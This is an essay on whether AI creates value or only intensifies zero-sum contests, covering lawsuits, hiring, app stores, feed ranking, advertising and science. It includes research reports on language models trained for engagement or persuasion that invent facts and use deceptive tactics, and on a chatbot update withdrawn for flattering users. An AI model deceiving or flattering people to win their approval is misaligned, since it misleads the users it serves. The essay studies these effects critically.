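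In American lawsuits, for example, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose lawyers spend $1 reviewing each of 100,000 documents. If AI cuts that to ten cents, the bill for those documents falls from $100,000 to $10,000. But the opponent may now reasonably ask for a million documents, because reviewing them no longer looks like an excessive burden, and that brings the bill back to $100,000. The extra work isn't necessarily wasted, since the additional documents may include an email that proves the case. But each side also has reason to demand documents just to wear the other down.

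The strongest argument for AI in litigation is that it could help people who have no lawyer. A tenant facing eviction might lose to a landlord's lawyer despite being right. With a good AI, the tenant could find the relevant rule and file a proper answer. In the contest model, more evenly matched sides waste more effort, but the model doesn't account for who deserves to win, which a court is supposed to consider. The extra effort is worth something if it makes the right side win more often.

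If AI lets lawyers work faster and file twice as much, but the number of judges stays the same, everyone waits longer, including people whose cases never involved AI. Judges could use AI too, but people may be less willing to let a machine decide a case than to let one draft a complaint.

Tax avoidance is closer to pure value capture. The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) compares tax loopholes to flaws in software, and tax lawyers to the hackers who search for them. It cites an estimate that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in US taxes in 2017. The government lost the money the companies kept, and other taxpayers had to make up the difference or go without some public service. The money spent finding the loopholes was an additional cost. If AI finds a loophole quickly, almost nobody outside the company benefits.

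Loopholes also last longer than most software flaws because legislators have to agree to close them. In 2017 Congress passed a tax law with a mistake that left some bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress took two years to repeal it. Tax authorities can also use AI to look for loopholes, and they can sometimes close one with a ruling, but often they would find problems they can't fix.

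### Job applications when everyone can write well

A good cover letter used to be useful to employers partly because it took effort. When a letter took two hours, people wrote one only for jobs they really wanted, and careful people wrote better ones. If AI can write it in two minutes, an employer that used to get 100 letters might get 1,000, all of them polished. Applicants would save time on each letter, but each would have ten times as many competitors, and the employer would learn less about any of them.

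*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models the same problem for work samples, such as a programming task that applicants do at home. Applicants can spend their time on creative work, where ability matters, or on routine work, which AI makes much more productive. Suppose an hour of creative work adds ten points to a strong applicant's score and four to a weak one's, while an hour of routine work with AI adds six to either. The strong applicant does the creative work, the weak one uses the AI, and the strong one still scores higher. If a better AI adds twelve points an hour, both use it and get the same score, so the employer can't tell from the test who is more able.

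To test the model, Qiu and colleagues examined nearly 1,500 programs submitted to machine-learning competitions. Stronger competitors used a larger number of creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine techniques. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the results support only the hopeful half of the model, in which AI is weak and tests still work.

They recommend that employers set more creative tasks, and some employers are already changing their tests. Many technology and law firms have replaced take-home exercises with live, supervised ones, and Google is trying out interviews in which applicants use an AI assistant to fix broken code and must check its answers. Setting more creative tasks helps only while AI can't do the creative part, so it may not work for long.

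If a polished application letter no longer helps anyone stand out, applicants can benefit by spending less time on letters, at least until employers find something else to judge. If employers turn to live interviews, applicants will practice for those, and if they turn to personal recommendations, people without connections will lose out. For research assistants who hope to enter a PhD program, *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* predicts that professors' recommendation letters will depend more on work they have watched the assistant do, because a polished result could hide how little the assistant contributed.

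These contests can also escalate without AI. The same paper reports that annual submissions to the top five economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the journals published slightly fewer articles. The acceptance rate fell from about 15% to 6%, and the average article became almost three times as long. Some of the extra pages were useful checks on the results, but economists also added pages because editors had come to expect them.

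### More code, but no more users

In software, researchers can follow AI's effect from the first line of code to the user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

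The researchers also used app store data to see whether people were using more new software. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before AI agents arrived, and about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new apps were flat on Google's store and falling on Chrome's.

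At first sight, developers' gains seem to cancel out. They produce far more, but users' attention doesn't grow, so each new app gets a smaller share of it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the flat usage.

But rivalry can't easily explain the drop from 180% to 30%, because it happens before an app competes with others. The researchers think the cause is the work people still do themselves. If a project takes four days of writing code and six days of reviewing and testing it, then even an AI that writes all the code instantly leaves six days of work, and the developer can finish only two-thirds more projects. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames ways of working that predate AI. If that is right, releases will catch up as AI takes over the later steps. The newer tools already help with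 some of them.

The flat usage has other possible explanations. Many of the new apps may be bad. If AI lets someone publish a half-finished idea in a weekend, more people will do it, and users will ignore the results. It may also be too early to tell, because the data cover barely a year of AI agents, and even a good app can take longer than that to attract users.

Ratings and downloads are also a poor measure of how much good an app does. The researchers argue that if the new apps suited people's needs better, more of them would pass the ten-rating mark. That rules out many moderately popular new apps, but not useful apps with very few users. Someone who spends an evening making an app for a parent with a rare illness may be very glad to have it, even if it never gets a rating. The study also leaves out the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies. If a hospital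 used AI to build a better scheduling system, its patients might wait less, but that benefit wouldn't show up in app store data.

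## Attention: social media, advertising and persuasion

One explanation for the flood of little-used apps is that people have limited time to use them. The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in a 1971 essay. He reasoned that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

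Companies funded by advertising compete for a nearly fixed amount of attention, because nobody has more than 24 hours a day. An app can also take time from sleep or friends, in which case the loss falls outside the competition between companies. The quality of time online can change too. If AI made every post funnier, no platform would gain on another, but users would enjoy themselves more. Whether users benefit from AI therefore depends heavily on whether platforms profit most from posts that people are glad to have seen.

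### How a feed chooses

A social media feed is a ranked list. For each post it might show you, the platform's software estimates how likely you are to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then records what you do and uses that to improve its predictions. Platforms call this measured activity "engagement". Twitter published its formula in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

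The weights strongly affect the ranking. In Twitter's code, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a former Facebook data scientist's reading of the code from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Suppose you have a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 1% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.37. If you have a 5% chance of liking an insult to a politician you admire and a 4% chance of replying, the insult scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 27 = 1.1 and appears first, even if nobody at the company wants to make you angry.

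X (formerly Twitter) has since switched to making these predictions with a model based on Grok, from Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the model learns from each user's history and that X has removed all hand-written features. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted reactions, according to xAI's *X algorithm*. A much more intelligent model would predict more accurately whether you would reply to a post, but the company would still decide how much weight to give a reply.

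### What people engage with and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, shuffled together.

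Tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's picks also showed more hostility toward the other political side, and reading them made people feel worse about that side. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's picks scored only 0.06 higher than the chronological tweets overall, and its political picks scored 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

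The gap between 0.47 for anger and 0.06 for what people said they wanted is hard to explain if the ranking mainly served its users. Still, it isn't obvious that the survey answers are the better guide. People may tell a researcher that they want civil debate and then enjoy heated arguments, and anyone who disliked the algorithm could switch to the chronological feed. The posts the algorithm picked also made readers slightly happier.

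Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore wouldn't automatically make them more tolerant. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

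Their study measured people's feelings just after each tweet. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting effects by randomly assigning American users of X to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off didn't move them back. One likely reason is that users with the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, according to a Nature Asia summary, and those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

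Gauthier and colleagues' experiment found no significant change in how much people disliked the other party, and neither did earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. So the evidence that feeds increase this dislike is weaker than the evidence that they can change people's opinions. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift in opinions, but an owner who wanted one would now know it was possible.

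### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

If people kept using a platform only because they enjoyed it, they would be sorry to see it disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because they knew they might get a randomly chosen offer and that their answers would determine whether they received the money.

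The researchers then changed the question by asking students to imagine that all participants at their university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all the participants to quit together. The table shows users' average answers, from the same team's policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

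| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **To quit alone** | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| **To quit when others have offers to quit too** | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| **For everyone to quit together** | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when TikTok is around. Quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. So users stay on an app that they would, on average, pay to remove from campus. Two rivals are in the same kind of trap when both buy an AI that leaves them worse off, though the people trapped here are friends.

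Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users did not want to pay for a shutdown, and many of them presumably just like the app. Among users who wished the app didn't exist but kept using it, the most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. In the same experiment on map apps, students valued the apps even when everyone would lose them together, so the social media result probably isn't just general irritation with phones.

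The sample is a weakness because only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to quit for a month may like these apps less than others do. Participants also couldn't be sure that a campus shutdown would happen. Fewer TikTok users wanted a permanent end than a four-week break. While 60% put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

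The study also suggests that a company can keep users either by improving its app or by making life harder for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubble on an iPhone that marks a message from someone with a different phone. Better AI could make this problem worse, because an AI that told you exactly which party you were about to miss would be much more effective at keeping you than a colored bubble.

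### Moloch's Bargain

The people who write posts also compete for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI to win an audience makes it less honest. The title refers to Alexander's essay, and the paper has become popular evidence for the idea that competition corrupts AI.

El and Zou used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They instructed the models to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, while staying faithful to the source.

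The audience was another AI, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters. The paper's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter Shakespearean actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions and each character chose one. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the characters preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material, while GPT-4o checked the texts for several kinds of bad behavior.

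The most striking result in the abstract is that a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% boost means that the characters chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody measured whether people would spend more time reading. "Disinformation" means that the post contained a number that wasn't in the article. In one example, the death toll from a bombing changed from at least 78 in the article to 80 in the post.

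| | Win rate | Posts with new numbers, before | Posts with new numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, trained on preferred posts** | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| **Qwen, trained on comments too** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Llama, trained on preferred posts** | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| **Llama, trained on comments too** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 188.6% comes from the second row, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts per hundred. Llama also became more popular, but its rate fell. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time the average rise across the four trained models was 9.2%, and three of the four invented fewer numbers than before.

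The abstract's other pairings are even less reliable, because they combine results from different models. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the version of Llama that gained 6.3% showed only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the 14.0% rise came from the version trained on comments. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric came from Qwen.

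Some of the findings hold up better. With the first audience, bad behavior increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the second, it increased in 13, including all eight comparisons of populist speeches and misleading sales pitches. The share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from about 27% to 30% with the first audience. The researchers ran GPT-4o's checks three times. Its judgments were fairly consistent, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

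The rates also limit how much the dishonesty could have helped. Even if all of the 4.8% of posts with new numbers had won, instead of half of them, that would explain only 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. So the paper is better evidence that training for popularity fails to filter out falsehoods than that falsehoods make posts more popular.

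El and Zou also tested one model on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales texts for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's text 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the AI audience. The researchers treated these as 925 independent choices, but each person made about 24 of them, so their statistics overstate the certainty of the result. The test shows that training with a simulated audience can make a model's sales texts more appealing to humans, but not that people reward deception, because GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of that model's pitches as misleading, up from 2.3%.

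These gains are all over an untrained rival. If two candidates both used the trained model, each would win half the time, as before, and voters would read a few more populist speeches. That would fit the cancellation premise well, though the effect here is small. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on campaign speeches, the company's system blocked the training, but it allowed training on the sales and social media tasks. Such a block doesn't affect anyone who downloads an open model and trains it themselves.

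### Training AI only to persuade

No one seems to have directly replicated El and Zou's experiment. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, and its results are more alarming. Small models acted as prosecutors in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and another AI played the juror. Almost all of the models' reward came from moving the juror toward conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a checker could count the claims a model had made up.

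The smaller model could raise a stubborn juror's confidence in guilt from 10% to 59% before training, and to 96% afterwards. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. One case concerned the killing of a man in white clothes during a ghost scare in 1804. A model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, but this was not in the evidence.

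These models had no competitors, so rewarding persuasion was enough to produce the lies. Competition may even help honesty in some settings, since a defense lawyer would have pointed out that the claim about the phantom was invented. But competition also explains why companies would keep rewarding persuasion without penalizing dishonesty. When Wei and colleagues penalized dishonest and coercive tactics, the number of such tactics fell by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter, compared with three-quarters or more without the penalty. An AI trained to be honest would therefore be worse at selling, at least to customers who never check its claims.

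After being taught to recognize invented claims, the models became almost perfect at it but used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

People are harder to persuade than AI jurors. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with 19 language models. Training models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The strongest reason to take the simulated results seriously is that the same trade-off appeared with real people.

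### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

Outside the laboratory, people are already using AI to compete for attention. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran nearly a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 through an AI detector, which scored each post from 0 (human writing) to 1 (AI writing). A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more reactions and comments per post in the second half of their posting period, while those whose score fell by that much got 6.4% fewer.

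Most of the association between AI use and higher engagement disappeared once the researchers accounted for a few simple features. AI-assisted posts were longer, had fewer links to other sites and asked more often for comments, shares and follows. Readers therefore don't seem to have been rewarding better ideas. AI may not have caused the extra engagement, since people who badly want a post to succeed may both use AI and ask for comments. The detector also wrongly labeled 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

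Using AI may help one author but not all authors at once. The heaviest AI users wrote 173 words per post and the lightest wrote 144. Someone who reads 2,500 words a day can read 17 of the shorter posts but only 14 of the longer ones. If everyone switched to AI, each post would face more competition for fewer readings, and authors who went back to writing short posts themselves might lose their remaining audience. The study can't show whether this is happening, because it compares authors with each other and leaves out the total time people spend on LinkedIn.

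### Advertising and generated video

Advertising funds most of this contest for attention. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that better AI recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in one quarter. Meta also said a new AI model had increased purchases and other responses to advertisements on Instagram by about 5%. These are Meta's own figures, and they don't show what people would otherwise have done with the time.

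More effective advertising doesn't necessarily make advertisers richer, because platforms usually sell each slot by auction. Suppose two shops each make $20 on a pair of running shoes, and showing someone an ad has a 1% chance of producing a sale. The slot is worth 20 cents to each shop, so they bid each other up to about that price. If AI doubles the chance of a sale for both, the price rises to about 40 cents. Neither shop gains, and the platform's income from the slot doubles. Buyers gain if the AI finds people who need shoes, but not if it talks people into shoes they don't need, and the platform earns the same in both cases.

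AI also makes the posts. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a TikTok assistant that writes scripts for creators and a YouTube tool that generates video ideas. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of AI-generated video. Such feeds could eventually make a new video for each viewer, using the same predictions that now rank existing posts. The results might be pleasant, such as endless cartoons about a child's own dog, or much harder to stop watching than anything a human would think to film.

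### Chatbots that sell and flatter

People increasingly ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed, and advertisers are following them. Since December 2025, Meta has used many people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. That promise matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because readers can see an ad beside an article but would have no way of noticing that a chatbot had recommended a worse product because its maker paid for ads.

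Companies can also try to influence a chatbot without paying its owner, by rewriting their web pages to suit it. *CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds of creators adapting their pages to an AI that ranked them. Across six subjects, the features that helped a page rank well became less reliable indicators of its quality, as judged independently. The ranking AI never changed, whereas a real company would presumably update its own, so the result illustrates the risk these incentives create more than it predicts what will happen.

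A chatbot can also compete for attention by flattering its users. Developers often train models on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. If people give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that praise their business plan and 50% of answers that find the flaw in it, training on those ratings teaches the model to praise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on human feedback also became more deceptive.

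OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, so companies don't always give in to the incentive to flatter. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many users complained that it brought the old one back for paying customers. Some users said they missed its warmth. A company that makes its chatbot franker than its competitors' can expect some similar complaints, and it can't easily tell users harmed by flattery from users who simply prefer a friendly chatbot.

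Chatbots could also relieve the shortage of attention. Simon argued that a computer system helps with information overload only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An assistant that reads 200 emails and tells you about the three that matter would meet that condition. It could also skip engagement bait for you. But it would have to serve your interests, and an assistant funded by advertising partly serves advertisers.

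### Ranking for agreement

Instead of rewarding engagement, platforms could use its best-known alternative, which gives more weight to posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of one party and 10% of the other like an angry post, while 45% of each like a calmer one. If the parties are of equal size, the angry post gets more likes overall, 50% against 45%. If the platform multiplies the two parties' approval instead, the angry post scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the calmer one scores 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20.

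X already uses the principle in Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if users who have usually disagreed with each other in the past rate it as helpful. Milli and colleagues tried a milder version for whole feeds. They ranked tweets by what users said they wanted and broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with more tweets from the reader's own side.

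People on opposing sides can agree on something false, and an unpopular minority with a good argument would do badly under a rule that rewards agreement between the sides. Anyone with enough AI-run accounts could also pretend to be both sides. And a platform that shows fewer fights may lose to competitors some of the extra time that engagement ranking brings in. It might recover that time if users stayed for years because they liked what they saw, but advertisers pay for the time users spend this quarter.

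## How much of AI's work benefits everyone

Armies, trading firms and advertisers are the obvious places to look for the most competitive uses of AI, so those examples can't show how common such uses are. Someone who asks a chatbot what a blood test result means isn't competing with anyone. If most uses are like that, the rivalry premise is wrong about what people mainly want from AI, and the cancellation premise applies to only a small part of what AI does.

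Competition may even produce the benefits. AI companies offer free versions of their chatbots partly because users could otherwise go to a rival. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, had an AI sort about 1.1 million messages by whether they were for work. People had sent the messages from personal ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. The AI's instructions counted "rewrite this HR complaint" as work, for example, but not "does ice reduce pimples?" In June 2024, 53% of messages were unrelated to work. A year later the figure was 73%, and people were sending 2.6 billion messages a day. In early 2026, the split between work and other uses followed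 past trends, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August.

People use Claude more for work than for personal matters, but the personal share is growing. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that 42% of conversations on the Claude website in February were personal, up from 35% three months earlier. Programming and related computer work made up 35%. The report also covers more automated uses, in which companies' own software calls the model. Among these, the shares of sales outreach (such as finding likely customers and drafting cold emails) and of trading (such as watching markets and proposing investments) at least doubled in three months. This fits Turner's forecast that zero-sum work will grow, but three months is a short time, and both shares may have been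 small to begin with.

The table sorts the main uses by whether they probably create value or compete for it. The percentages come from Chatterji and colleagues and are shares of ChatGPT messages. The last row comes from Anthropic's March report.

| Use | Share | Best guess | Why the guess may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking up facts, products and recipes** | 24% | Creates value | A lawyer may be looking for a way to beat the other side |
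| **Tutoring and teaching** | 10.2% | Creates value | A student may only want to outrank classmates |
| **How-to advice** | 8.5% | Creates value | A landlord may be asking how to keep a deposit |
| **Writing and editing** | 24% | Unclear | It could be a thank-you letter or a cover letter |
| **Images and other media** | 7% | Unclear | It could be a birthday card or an advertisement |
| **Programming** | 4.2% | Unclear | It could be for a hospital or a trading firm |
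| **Sales outreach and automated trading** | At least doubled | Competes for value | A cold email may tell a buyer about something useful |

All this is partly guesswork, because the test of whether a use creates value is who would be worse off without it, and it is rarely possible to tell that from a message. None of OpenAI's 24 categories is specifically for attempts to beat someone. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude's outputs into more than 30 types and noted that the purpose can't be inferred from the type. For example, 44% of plans and strategies were for work and 49% were personal. Even knowing the purpose isn't always enough, because a business plan might be for the only bakery in a village or for the fifth on the same street.

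Writing at work probably includes much of AI's competitive use, such as sales pitches, bids for contracts and threatening letters. It made up about 40% of work messages on ChatGPT, or 11% of all messages. But about two-thirds of all writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework the user's own text, which can benefit everyone who reads it, as with a clearer safety manual. Personal use can be competitive too, such as polishing a dating profile.

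The answer also depends on whose conversations researchers study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 55% to 64% of conversations were personal. In three of the four countries, earning money online was among the five most common kinds of work conversation, which could range from teaching children abroad to mass-producing spam. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian conversations from a public collection with OpenAI's worldwide data. Writing made up a similar share of work conversations in both, at 38% and 40%. But self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, made up 41% of non-work conversations in the Australian sample and 11% in OpenAI's. This gap probably comes more from the sample than from how Australians use ChatGPT.

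If half of work messages and a tenth of the others were attempts to beat someone, such attempts would make up 21% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts. The first two figures are invented, but even if they are much too low, most of what people ask chatbots for isn't part of a contest. The objection to the rivalry premise therefore looks strong for chatbots.

### What the studies leave out

These studies leave out much of what armies and advertisers do with AI, though. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, and acknowledges that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Studies of chatbot messages also miss the software Meta uses to choose advertisements, because that doesn't involve anyone messaging a chatbot. Anthropic's reports can't cover the military's use of Claude because the company could not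 see it.

Counting messages also gives a recipe the same weight as a request to email 10,000 strangers. Another option is to measure computing power. According to Anthropic, a typical work conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as much text, including the model's reasoning, as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much as the median. So one app takes roughly as much computing as 15 explanations. But computing power doesn't measure benefit either, since something useless can take more of it than a short answer that saves a life.

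AI budgets for advertising, war and science are hard to compare because there are no sound totals, and the available figures measure different things. Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, but that is what advertisers paid for space, not spending on AI. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and much of that was for the drones and boats themselves. Scientists' spending on AI is scattered across grants, company budgets and ordinary subscriptions. Advertisers and biologists may also use the same model, which makes its cost hard to divide between them.

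Even perfect accounts of AI spending would be a poor measure of AI's benefits and harms. In the simple contest model, when both sides adopted AI, their effort doubled but their spending stayed the same. Benefits can be just as hard to see in spending figures. A nurse who uses a free chatbot to explain a prescription in a patient's own language adds nothing to anyone's spending on AI.

### Mathematics, proteins and diagnosis

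The best evidence of shared benefits comes from science and medicine, where AI achieved a great deal in 2026. Fiercely competing companies did much of this work, so it also shows what their rivalry can produce.

Everyone can use a theorem without using it up. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December Anthropic settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a five-page paper, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*.

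Rivalry probably sped this up, since a famous proof is good publicity for an AI company. But only one party can be first, so credit is a positional good, and it is already disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. The public gained two theorems, but it may also lose something if mathematicians stop discussing unfinished ideas for fear that a company's agents will finish them first. It could also take a long time for either theorem to make anyone healthier or richer.

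Protein design is closer to practical use. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models, with some help from specialized ones, designed proteins that showed signs of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026). Many drugs work by binding to something in the body, but most of the work of making a safe medicine comes after finding a molecule that binds. OpenAI had a commercial reason to do this, which was to show customers that its general-purpose models can do work that usually takes specialized ones. Whether everyone would gain from a resulting drug depends on who owns the patent and what they charge. Patients who can't afford it might have to wait years for a cheap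 copy.

Microsoft's study of diagnosis is the most impressive of these results for ordinary people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. Because the cases were simulated, the study can't show how many real patients would recover. Microsoft competes with other companies that want to sell AI to hospitals, which gives it a reason to build a good system and could keep the price down.

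In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing, much as it did for programmers who wrote far more code but released only a little more software. Rivalry also affects the benefit, since scientists who use the saved hours for experiments may discover something useful to everyone, while those who use them for extra grant applications will mostly be taking money from other scientists.

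### When contests pay for something useful

Spending on contests can also produce technology that helps everyone. The US military built GPS and funded the network that grew into the internet. Google makes most of its money from advertising, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. Google also paid for much of the work on AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google's DeepMind lab put predictions for about 200 million proteins online for free, and two of the lab's scientists shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

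How much credit the contests deserve depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI for choosing advertisements, and $5 million of that produces a method that doctors can also use. The public could have had the method for $5 million, but nobody would have known in advance which $5 million to spend, and governments often fail to fund research even when it is cheap.

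Outsiders also benefit less when rivalry makes companies secretive. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their products on it, which gives Google a good reason to keep the next such idea to itself. Technology developed for peaceful purposes can also end up being used in a contest, as Claude was when it went from being a general assistant to being part of the Pentagon's targeting system.

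### "Machines of Loving Grace"

The best-known case for shared benefits is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much such an AI would help, given that experiments take time, data may be missing and people may not cooperate.

Amodei thinks AI would help biology enormously. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, 50 to 100 years of progress would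 take five to ten. Amodei doubts that a century's progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments can't be hurried. The results he considers likely include eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

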